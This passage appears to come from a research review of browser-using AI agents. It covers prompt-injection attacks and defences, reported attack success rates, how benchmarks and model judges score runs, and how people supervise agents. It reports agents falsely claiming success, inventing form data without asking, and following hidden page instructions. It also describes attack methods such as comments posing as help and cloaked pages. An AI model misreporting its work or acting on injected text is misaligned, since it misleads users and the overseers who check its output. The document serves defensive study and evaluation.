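Both planners ran on gpt-6-luna with instructions to obey injected text, so neither figure is an attack rate for ordinary agents. This setup is a sensible way to test a defence that is supposed to work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions, but the 73.1% doesn't measure how often attackers get a model to do so.

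Most of the attacks that got past INTACT's planner asked the agent to use the attacker's element. In 101 cases, the model proposed clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step in a form. The user might not spot the problem in the consent request, but such requests would be fairly rare, since 979 of the 1,091 tasks needed none when there was no attack.

Iqbal reports that the design also disrupted 40 tasks (3.7%), meaning that a model judged only the conventional plan suitable for those tasks. The judge was the same model as the planners, nobody carried out the plans, and the judge couldn't decide on about a third of them. It also rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones, so the true disruption rate could be higher.

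INTACT was also much slower, taking 83 seconds to plan a typical task instead of 2.5, and 55 calls to the model instead of one. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel could cut the time to 12.5 seconds. The cost was less than half a cent per task.

For a shopper, the more serious limit is that the planner can't compare values across elements. On the kettle page, it would process the $39 and $29 prices in separate calls, so it couldn't tell which was lower. An agent that receives the whole text can compare them, but an attacker's note in that text can then influence its clicks on other elements.

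### People are deceived by pages too

A common reply is that this is not new, because web pages have always deceived people. Iqbal notes that OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. In one test Iqbal cites, researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. Everything on the page was visible to the user, and a person in a hurry might have made the same mistake.

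Attacks in visible content can be very effective. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use and two other agents through content such as public comments and ads. They wrote the text to look like help with the task, such as a notice that a newer version of the site would give a more complete answer, rather than as an order to ignore the user. Success rates ranged from 80% to 100% across different kinds of harm, including leaked passwords and posts in the user's name. These were 2025 agents, so the rates may be lower now.

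| Attack | Does it need a gap between what the person and the agent receive? | Does it need to persuade the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's structure | Yes, to stay hidden | Yes |
| Instructions in faint image text | Yes, to stay hidden | Yes |
| False facts served only to agents | Yes | Only to believe them |
| A price or button that changes before the click | Yes, in timing | No |
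| A visible comment that poses as help | No | Yes |
| A fake shop | No | Yes |

The reply is therefore fair for visible comments and fake shops, but much weaker for hidden instructions, because a person who never sees them cannot be fooled by them or become suspicious.

The distinction also affects which defences can work. Giving the agent only what appears on the screen would remove many hidden instructions, but it would also remove useful text such as the delivery charge, and it would not stop the comments that Shapira and colleagues used. A model that never followed a page's instructions would not act on those comments, but it could still treat the doctored résumé as accurate or click "Buy" after the price had changed.

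### Attack rates in developers' 2026 reports

Developers now publish some attack rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The rates for Anthropic's models come from different tests, so the table doesn't show a simple trend.

| Model and date | Type of agent | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operates a graphical interface | 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards; 57.1% by the 200th with them |
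| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser agent | 31% before safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also reports that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The type of task can therefore matter as much as the model. The 31% for Opus 4.8 comes from the headline of another VentureBeat article.

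Rates also depend on what the tester counts. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its approach between attempts, 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.0% against the model alone. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 76% of the time (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰).

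The attempts aren't independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured rate was 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others. Users need to know both the success rate per attempt and the share of situations an attacker can eventually break.

*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a large improvement. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios, and attackers can invent new ones. Anthropic also states in the system card that the model's biggest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection, including in browser use. The Decoder reports that in a more general test by the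 security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

*FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, which sells AI security, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It tests office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, not browsing in particular. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 0%, but it is a reason not to extend that figure to other kinds of work.

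OpenAI measured GPT-6 Sol's robustness to instructions in outside content at 97.13%, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). That is about one failure in 35. The score for direct attacks was 99.99%.

These numbers can't reliably rank the companies, because the companies differ in what they test and publish. VentureBeat's comparison of earlier models found that Anthropic tested four kinds of agent work, while OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 from known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3. An agent with no published rate may be more or less safe than one with a reported rate of 3%.

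## Checks of benchmarks and automatic judges

The success rate for ordinary browsing depends on how the tester decides that the agent completed the task, just as much as an attack rate depends on what the tester counts as a successful attack. The tester may also check a different version of the page than the agent received.

### How a run gets its score

One method checks the final state of the site. Dai and colleagues use a script that queries Salesforce directly after each run to check, for example, whether the agent created the right record. The script also awards partial credit for milestones. This method treats text-based and screenshot-based agents alike, but it can't check tasks that leave the site unchanged, such as looking up the price of a kettle.

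The script can also pass an agent wrongly because of changes left by an earlier run. If the task is to add a kettle to the basket and an earlier run left one there, an agent that does nothing may pass. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found six such successes in its own tests, and counting them as failures reversed one of its conclusions.

When a task asks a question, benchmarks usually compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. Strict matching can reject correct answers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which WebArena rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it expected only the park's name. A looser check that only looks for "$39" somewhere in the answer would wrongly accept "It costs $39 or $29". *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 WebArena tasks with this kind of check, and its developers also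 corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels.

In the third method, a person or a language model judges a recording of the run, which usually includes screenshots, the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. The judge can accept a valid solution that nobody anticipated, but has no information about the page beyond what the recording shows.

### Expert verdicts on 1,302 runs

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to test automatic scoring against expert opinion. They collected 1,302 runs on five benchmarks, using agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. The first three could use screenshots as well as text, while Llama worked from text alone. The settings didn't limit the text to visible elements.

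Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the site or its accessibility tree if the screenshots weren't enough. A second expert also labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases.

The table compares three ways of scoring the WebArena runs.

| Agent | Experts | WebArena's own rules | GPT-4o judging from page text |
|---|---|---|---|
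| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules scored every agent too low, and the judge scored every agent too high. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, whereas the experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

### Judges with screenshots and judges with page text

Lù and colleagues also gave the same judging models either the final accessibility tree or the final screenshot. In the next table, precision is the share of runs the judge passed that experts also passed. Recall is the share of runs the experts passed that the judge also passed.

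| Judge | Precision with tree | Precision with screenshot | Recall with tree | Recall with screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 64.5% | 86.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 64.5% | 89.8% | 86.1% |

All four judges recognised more successes with the tree, perhaps because it covers more of the page than one screenshot. The effect on precision was small and inconsistent. When GPT-4o mini received both the tree and the screenshot, its precision was 62.1%, lower than with the screenshot alone.

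GPT-4o mini still had 60.7% precision and 73.9% recall when it received neither. It must have based many of its verdicts on the agent's actions and the agent's account of them, so an incorrect account could lead to a wrong verdict. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and a judge without the screenshot accepted the claim.

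A judge given only screenshots can catch when an agent uses the wrong row, but it can't confirm something the agent read in off-screen text.

### Online-Mind2Web and other tests on live sites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run using the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's computer-use agent on Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents, including Browser Use, completed between 28% and 31%.

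These scores were much lower than the roughly 90% that some developers had reported on WebVoyager, an earlier set of tasks on 15 live sites. Part of the difference arose because WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one result solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web.

Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge called WebJudge. It lists the task's requirements, selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It doesn't rely on the agent's final answer, because agents often made false claims in their answers. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs.

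That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most agents failed most tasks. Browser Use succeeded in 30% of its runs, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people 70% of the time. WebJudge agreed with them on 89.3% of those runs. The people and WebJudge also worked from the same kind of evidence. If an agent used text that no screenshot showed, both could reject a correct result, and this would count as agreement.

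Selecting screenshots from the whole run seems to help automatic judges. On the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge, which selects screenshots this way, had 73.7% precision with GPT-4o. The same version of GPT-4o had 68.1% precision with only the final screenshot and 69.8% with the final tree. With o4-mini, WebJudge reached 82.0% precision but missed many successful runs.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested these judges again in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. On 106 Online-Mind2Web runs, WebJudge with o4-mini passed 40% of those that people had failed. Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, passed only 8% of them but failed 31% of the runs that people had passed. They then used the Universal Verifier to rescore two agents, one running on Microsoft's small Fara-7B model and one on GPT-5 with numbered screenshots.

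| Benchmark | Fara-7B, original judge | Fara-7B, Universal Verifier | GPT-5, original judge | GPT-5, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | 39.6% | 23.2% | 62.5% | 39.9% |

The lower scores aren't necessarily the true ones, because the Universal Verifier rejects many real successes. Correcting each judge for its measured errors doesn't settle the matter either. For GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web, if *p* is the true success rate, the calculations are:

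```
Universal Verifier: 0.486 = 0.69p + 0.08(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.67
WebJudge:           0.620 = 0.88p + 0.40(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.46
```

The two estimates differ by 21 percentage points. The error rates came from runs by Fara-7B and evidently don't apply to GPT-5. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so neither estimate is much evidence about the best current agents.

People can also miss things in recordings. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had overlooked a real mistake, but others may have deferred to the verifier.

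### Audits of recorded verdicts

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven the task was impossible or something in the test environment blocked it.

The type of error depended on the scoring method. WebArena's checks wrongly marked five of 23 runs as failures. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, five of 23 failures came from problems such as broken search engines and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block automated visitors). WorkArena checks the records in ServiceNow, a workplace software platform, and none of its 24 verdicts was clearly wrong.

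Lù and colleagues found that benchmark rules recognised only 55.9% of successes. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Dong and colleagues' 10.7%, which is the share of runs failed by the rules that were actually successes. Suppose experts pass 260 of 1,000 runs, about the average rate in AgentRewardBench. The rules would recognise 145 of these and miss 115. With the measured precision of 83.8%, they would pass 173 runs in all and fail 827. The 115 missed successes would be 14% of the runs they failed, fairly close to Dong and colleagues' figure.

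Dong and colleagues also had two models judge the runs with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model's 150 verdicts and 13 of the other's, and both models found fewer runs that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. The audit included no runs marked as successes, so it can't be used to estimate how many of those were marked wrongly.

Checking only the runs where two scoring methods disagree also misses any mistakes they share. *Back to Basics* (2026) compared a model judge with scripted checks on 3,689 runs, and the two agreed on 90.5% to 95.9% of them, depending on the agent. A person reviewed a sample of the disagreements and judged that the agent had succeeded in 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge had passed, and in 19 of the 24 that only the scripts had passed. Each method had therefore missed some successes.

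Very high agreement can also mean that the runs were easy to judge. Ishmam and Marino report that their scripted checks agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of runs by an agent that followed plans refined by people. That agent succeeded in 757 of 768 runs, so a judge that passed every run would have reached 98.6% agreement.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified as a revised version of WebArena with tasks and reference answers that have been audited. It checks the agent's final answer and a record of what the agent did on the site. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review every failure. They gave most weight to the state of the site, followed by screenshots, the results of actions, the final answer and the agent's own notes. The audit keeps both the original and corrected scores so readers can see how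 much the review changed them.

### A price that no screenshot shows

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the camp kettle to the basket and report its price. The page displays $39, but a line of text positioned off the screen gives the price as $34. A text-based agent that reads the full accessibility tree adds the kettle, reports $34 and stops without opening the basket.

The off-screen line could be left over from an old sale, or it could be the price the shop will charge at checkout.

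| Scoring method | Old price: the shop charges $39 | Current price: the shop charges $34 |
|---|---|---|
| Final state: is the kettle in the basket? | Pass | Pass |
| Answer: does it match the $39 on the screen? | Fail | Fail |
| Judge: do the screenshots support the answer? | Fail | Fail |
| Correct verdict | Fail | Pass |

Each method gives the same verdict in both cases, although the agent is right in only one of them. The final-state check does not test the price, and the other two methods rely on the displayed price being correct.

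The Universal Verifier gives screenshots precedence over an agent's claims, so it would probably treat the $34 as made up. This rule is sensible for catching invented facts, but a screenshot can't show whether a price was invented or came from off-screen text. A judge with the accessibility tree would find both prices and might accept the $34 even if it was out of date. WebJudge might pass the run in either case because it doesn't rely on the final answer.

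A recording of the agent's exact input would show where the $34 came from but not whether it was correct. For that, the tester has to check what the shop would charge. The WebArena-Lite audit similarly favors checking the state of the site over relying on screenshots.

### What a human baseline measures

A human baseline has a similar problem, because people usually do the tasks from the displayed page. Ishmam and Marino's baseline shows that people could do nearly all of the tasks, so an agent that scores lower has room to improve. But the gap doesn't show how much of the agent's difficulty comes from reading, because the agent received different information.

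A benchmark's mix of questions can favour people or agents, even if both read their own version of the page perfectly. On the original kettle page, a text-based agent would do better on questions about delivery, and people would do better on questions about the lid.

The comparison also depends on which people take part. In Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' study, sighted participants completed more tasks than blind and low-vision participants. Researchers could test reading alone by giving people and the model the same printed accessibility tree, but this would not measure ordinary browsing.

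Comparisons of effort have the same weakness. Xue and colleagues found that Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference on the tasks it completed. An agent that gets the full page as text may take fewer steps because it doesn't have to scroll, not because it understands the page better.

### What copied sites leave out

Working copies of websites let researchers repeat a test under the same conditions, but they leave out much of what agents encounter on the live web. A copied shop has no advertisers and no real need to ask visitors for consent to tracking. Unless researchers add ads, cookie notices and other companies' scripts, the test won't measure how agents deal with them. Ishmam and Marino added pop-up ads to their modern designs, but they had to decide what the ads looked like.

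Copies can have poor markup too, such as the link without a name in WebArena's shop administration page. But six copied sites can have only the faults of the software they run on, and real sites vary much more. *Region4Web* collected 21,974 pages from 253 real websites to train its system for grouping parts of a page. It kept only 2,052 (9%) and attributes most of the exclusions to "real-world website noise". The system's gains might therefore be smaller on messy live pages than on WebArena.

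Not every copy is fully isolated or complete either. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* found that agents on a copy of Reddit were on the public internet for 1% to 2% of their steps. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data they needed couldn't be downloaded.

Live benchmarks include real ads and markup but exclude some difficult sites. Xue and colleagues removed tasks on sites with strong protection against automated visitors, so their results don't show how often a user's agent would be blocked. Live tasks also go out of date. Of 650 older tasks they checked, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. A good score on a live benchmark may not apply to a particular shop, which supports Merj's case for testing on one's own site.

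### What to report

Dong and colleagues recommend publishing the software versions, the evaluation date and full recordings with screenshots. For browsing agents, a report also needs to say how much of the page the agent and the judge each received. A report on the kettle test could include these details:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Accessibility tree with names, roles and references, plus one screenshot per step |
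| Viewport | 1,280 by 720 pixels, with no resizing of screenshots |
| Off-screen content | Tree includes text below the fold and text moved off the screen |
| Filters | No ad blocker; embedded pages from other sites included; no length limit |
| Number of runs | 50 tasks, ten runs each, with results for every task |
| Date and versions | Test dates; exact versions of the model, harness, browser and site |
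| Scoring | Basket total checked in the shop's database; judge's input and uncorrected scores published |

A name such as "Browser Use with GPT-5" or a label such as "hybrid" would not be enough to show how much of the page the agent received.

A difference between two agents' scores is less reliable when it comes from fewer runs. With 300 tasks and a success rate near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Operator led Claude 3.7 by five points, or 15 tasks, on Online-Mind2Web, which isn't enough to be confident that it was the better agent. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times and found that its scores varied little, but rerunning the judge doesn't show how much an agent's own performance varies between runs.

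## Studies of people supervising browsing agents

Researchers testing an agent can record its exact input. People using a browsing agent at home usually see only the browser, an occasional request for approval, a list of steps or the finished result. They have to guess what the agent read from these.

Few studies have tested how well people supervise browsing agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar and Passi described research on overseeing agents as still largely conceptual. Their own study consists of interviews with 17 developers. The two most informative projects on catching a browsing agent's mistakes had 22 and 28 participants.

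### Watching the agent work

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied how people supervise an agent on pages designed to manipulate visitors. Its 16 mock sites imitated shops, social media and video services, and each contained one trick, such as a pre-ticked box or an unrequested item added to the basket. The 22 participants did eight of the tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a screenshot-based agent, beside a panel showing its plan as text. They could pause the recording, let it run to show approval, or skip ahead to show disagreement. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

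The paper states that people were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised a browsing agent. Its results table shows this in only ten tasks, with no difference in four and the opposite in two.

Even that count of ten overstates what the supervisors contributed. In an earlier test, Operator working alone avoided the trick in 11 of the 16 tasks, so a supervisor could do well on those 11 by letting the recording play. In the other five, Operator stopped and asked, leaving the decision to the person.

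| Trick in the five tasks where Operator asked | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems necessary | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The average rises from 33% to 54%, though each figure comes from only about a dozen people. Supervisors often avoided a trick by ending the task, which was safe but left it unfinished. They did this when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions.

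We can't tell from the study how often supervisors catch an agent that has fallen for a trick, because the researchers chose the most careful agent they had tested.

Supervisors may also have noticed less of the page. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves. The difference is about 12 answers out of 176 and could be chance, but the interviews also suggest that supervisors saw less. Several people had looked only at the product Operator chose, and one "did not even see other ones". Thirteen had to guess the reasons for its choices. People also wanted to know whether Operator had checked for hidden fees or read the privacy terms, but they often couldn't tell from the recording.

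A live view is a good guide to what a screenshot-based agent could have read. If the agent leaves the kettle page without scrolling, an attentive supervisor can tell that it never received the $29 offer. The view shows little of what a text-based agent received. When an agent clicks a mislabelled button, the supervisor sees the wrong click but not the label that led to it. The view also doesn't expose cloaking, because the agent's browser displays the doctored page.

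### Approving plans and actions

A person can approve a plan at the start or individual actions along the way, instead of watching the agent throughout. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends both approving the plan and asking for confirmation before any action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 people on the live web. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through plans, but people were not correspondingly better at stepping in to correct such an action once it was visible. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement.

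This makes sense for reading errors. A person who reads the agent's plan before it opens the kettle shop can see that it intends to look only at new kettles, but can't tell that it will later mistake the old $49 price for the current one.

A confirmation request comes late enough for a person to catch a wrong price. If the agent asks "Buy the camp kettle for $49?", a person with the page open can see that the price is $39. But the request won't include the offer of a refurbished kettle if the agent never received it, and a person who approves a correct price may feel that they have checked the purchase. A request can also repeat the agent's mistake. With Merj's mislabelled buttons, a person could approve a click on "Save document" and the agent would press "Cancel". Consent requests in a defence such as Iqbal's have the same weakness unless they show the button as it appears on the page.

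The timing of confirmation requests affects how long a task takes. In a controlled experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. People had been dissatisfied with waiting until the end, when an early mistake may mean redoing much of the work. These figures don't measure whether people caught more errors.

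People may stop reading approval requests if they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that handle files and found that missing or ineffective user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both. These weren't browsing agents, and the reports can't show how often approval works. But a browsing agent's request would be similarly uninformative if it asked a shopper to approve "Click e7" without explaining what the click would do.

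### Step summaries

Many agents list their steps and summarise them in plain language. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people use these lists and summaries in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that lets users edit the plan, approve actions and take over the browser. Magentic-UI shows a text log, a live view and regular screenshots.

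In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. The researchers picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

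In the failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The log showed that the agent had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed the log. The browser showed only two items, so checking the basket there would have revealed the error.

The aquarium task depended more on what the agent had found. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

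A summary can reveal a guess if the agent reports that it guessed, but is much less likely to reveal something the agent never looked for. In most of the failed recipe searches, the heading of the appetizer section was on the screen, but the agent didn't scroll down to the recipes. The steps it did take could look sensible in a summary.

An agent's written reasons can sometimes show whether it failed to notice something or noticed it and didn't act. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 ran on Browser Use and gave their reasons with each action. Both mentioned a pre-ticked data-sharing box but left it ticked. Operator didn't give reasons by default, so the researchers asked for them after each task, which provides weaker evidence.

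### Reviewing a finished run

Magentic-UI's users wanted to leave it running while they did something else, then check the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore asked 12 people in their second study, eight of them from the first, to judge answers from completed runs on GPT-4o. The researchers tried three ways of displaying a run. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

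| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 7 min 7 s |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 min 54 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 9 min 2 s |

Each display came with different tasks, so the differences between displays may partly reflect how hard the errors were to find. But people's explanations support the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a process look tidy while hiding what went wrong within a step. The checklist shows people what must be true of the answer, such as that a train fare is for a Friday.

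The third study built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with an imitation of the ordinary one. Twelve new participants had about five minutes to judge each run of an agent using GPT-5. Half of the runs gave wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came entirely from correct answers. People rejected two of these with the imitation and none with the new interface.

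Participants became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Catching an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance.

One cause may be that the researchers wrote the checklists from the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. They chose this design because a real system would have the same problem. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves. People checking a pizza order at home would probably check less thoroughly.

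In the second study, Magentic-UI sometimes cited text without scrolling to it, or took its screenshot before the page had loaded. The researchers added screenshots by hand so that participants could see the information the agent had used. Nobody does this in ordinary use, so in these cases the reviewer finds a claim with no screenshot to support it.

*HANSEL* (2026) presents a tool that reconstructs the pages an agent visited and highlights the passages behind its claims. If the agent answered from the model's own knowledge without opening a page, the reviewer finds no evidence page, a useful warning. The reviewer could confirm that $39 was on the kettle page, but the highlight wouldn't show whether the agent had missed a cheaper price. The tool also couldn't visibly highlight a price taken from off-screen text.

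### Attacks that work through the agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on noticing attacks, covered more than browsing. In it, 303 people worked with compromised agents in nine scenarios, including recruitment, email and software development. In one, a note hidden in a résumé made the agent favour a candidate. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident they could recognise risks from AI.

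Carelessness only partly explains why people miss these attacks. A person can read every visible word of a doctored résumé and not find the hidden note. They could still compare the candidates themselves and question the agent's recommendation, but the agent was supposed to save them that work.

Warnings had mixed effects. They often made people trust the agent more, apparently because a system that gives warnings seems open about its risks. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the task and make checking easy. For a hidden instruction, the warning could show the hidden sentence instead of a general caution about untrusted content.

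People can have access to evidence and still use it poorly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty programs with no visible sign of failure. Participants often missed the faults yet were highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't expose the problem, and others misread evidence of it.

### What a usable record would hold

A screen recording holds half of what a reviewer needs. Suppose the kettle shop has a button that displays "Buy now" but has the accessible name "Add to basket". A user asks a text-based agent to put the kettle in the basket, and the agent places an order. The recording shows the agent pressing "Buy now", which looks like disobedience. A better record would include these entries:

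| Entry for the step | In this example |
|---|---|
| Exact text given to the model | The tree, including: button "Add to basket" [ref=e7] |
| Exact image given to the model | None |
| Action and element chosen | Click e7, with its position on the page |
| What the page displayed there | "Buy now" |
| Difference | Name in the text and words on the screen don't match |

Developers can already inspect some of the page data behind an agent's actions. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a prototyping tool with a debugging view that shows the agent's screenshot, accessibility tree, full input, reasoning and action. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes an automatic evaluator that can retrieve the saved DOM, page address and numbered labels for a chosen step. Neither description mentions a list of differences between the text given to the model and the displayed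 page.

The harness has to record the input at the moment it sends it. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built a tool to record people and agents, which saves the DOM and accessibility tree when a page loads or its address changes. That suits a study of how people work, but if a price changed while the page stayed open, the saved tree could still contain the old price.

Differences between what an agent reads and what a person sees are hard to find automatically. A program can compare each button's accessible name with its displayed text and flag text that lies off the screen. But it would also flag every harmless icon that has a name and no visible words, such as the basket button on the original kettle page. To find words that appear only in an image, such as "Lid sold separately" in the photograph, it would need text recognition. It would help if the program first listed differences that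 involve an element the agent clicked or a fact in its answer.

Such a record also can't prove that the model used a particular line. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* proposes marking on the page which sections the agent read, but a harness can only mark the sections it sent to the model.

Length is a serious problem. If the tree of an ordinary home page has 30,000 characters, as assumed earlier for token costs, a run of 30 steps produces 900,000 characters. That is about 150,000 words, which would take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute, longer than the user would need to buy the kettle themselves. A practical design would show the few differences that matter and keep the rest for disputes. The NorthCUA evaluator works somewhat like this, with a compact summary and more detail on request.

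Software could also search the full record. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that look for important choices the agent never told the user about, and for evidence the user can check. A monitor that reads the full page text would also read any hidden instructions there, so it needs protection against them too.

Recording what the agent reads also creates a privacy risk. If the agent works in a logged-in browser, the record can include emails, addresses, medical appointments and other people's messages, even if the task needed none of them. The complete page text may reveal more than a video of the screen. Keeping the record on the user's own computer and deleting it after a set time would reduce the risk. Removing personal details before saving would also help, but an automatic filter could delete the sentence that misled the agent. A short list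 of differences is probably enough for a kettle search, but there is more reason to keep the full input for a while when the task involves a payment or a legal form.

### Supervisors who are blind or have low vision

Most of these arrangements assume that the supervisor can see the screen. Sighted people can follow an agent that points and clicks much as they do, but Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues note that blind and low-vision people get little feedback they can use. Screenshot-based agents are especially hard for them to follow because both the agent's input and the usual evidence of its actions are images.

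*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, Politecnico di Milano, 2026) describes observations of one man using Perplexity's Comet by voice in May 2026. He is a 31-year-old computer engineer with no sight in one eye and very little in the other, and he normally uses magnification and inverted colours. He had to find and configure a product on a commercial site and fill in a form on a public administration site. He liked how naturally he could talk to Comet and how it adjusted the detail of its answers.

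But while Comet worked, it gave no feedback he could hear. During one long delay, he knew it was still running because he could make out a coloured animation around the page and understood that such systems can be slow. A person with no sight would have had no sign from Comet that it was still running.

Comet also filled in the form with invented data without asking him, and on the commercial site it chose an option without telling him that there was a choice. Colazzo and Anzillotti don't say whether he discovered the invented data himself, so the study doesn't show whether voice supervision was enough to catch it. They acknowledge that one technically expert user can't represent blind and low-vision people in general. They mention as background that agentic browsers use both the DOM and screenshots, but they didn't test what Comet read.

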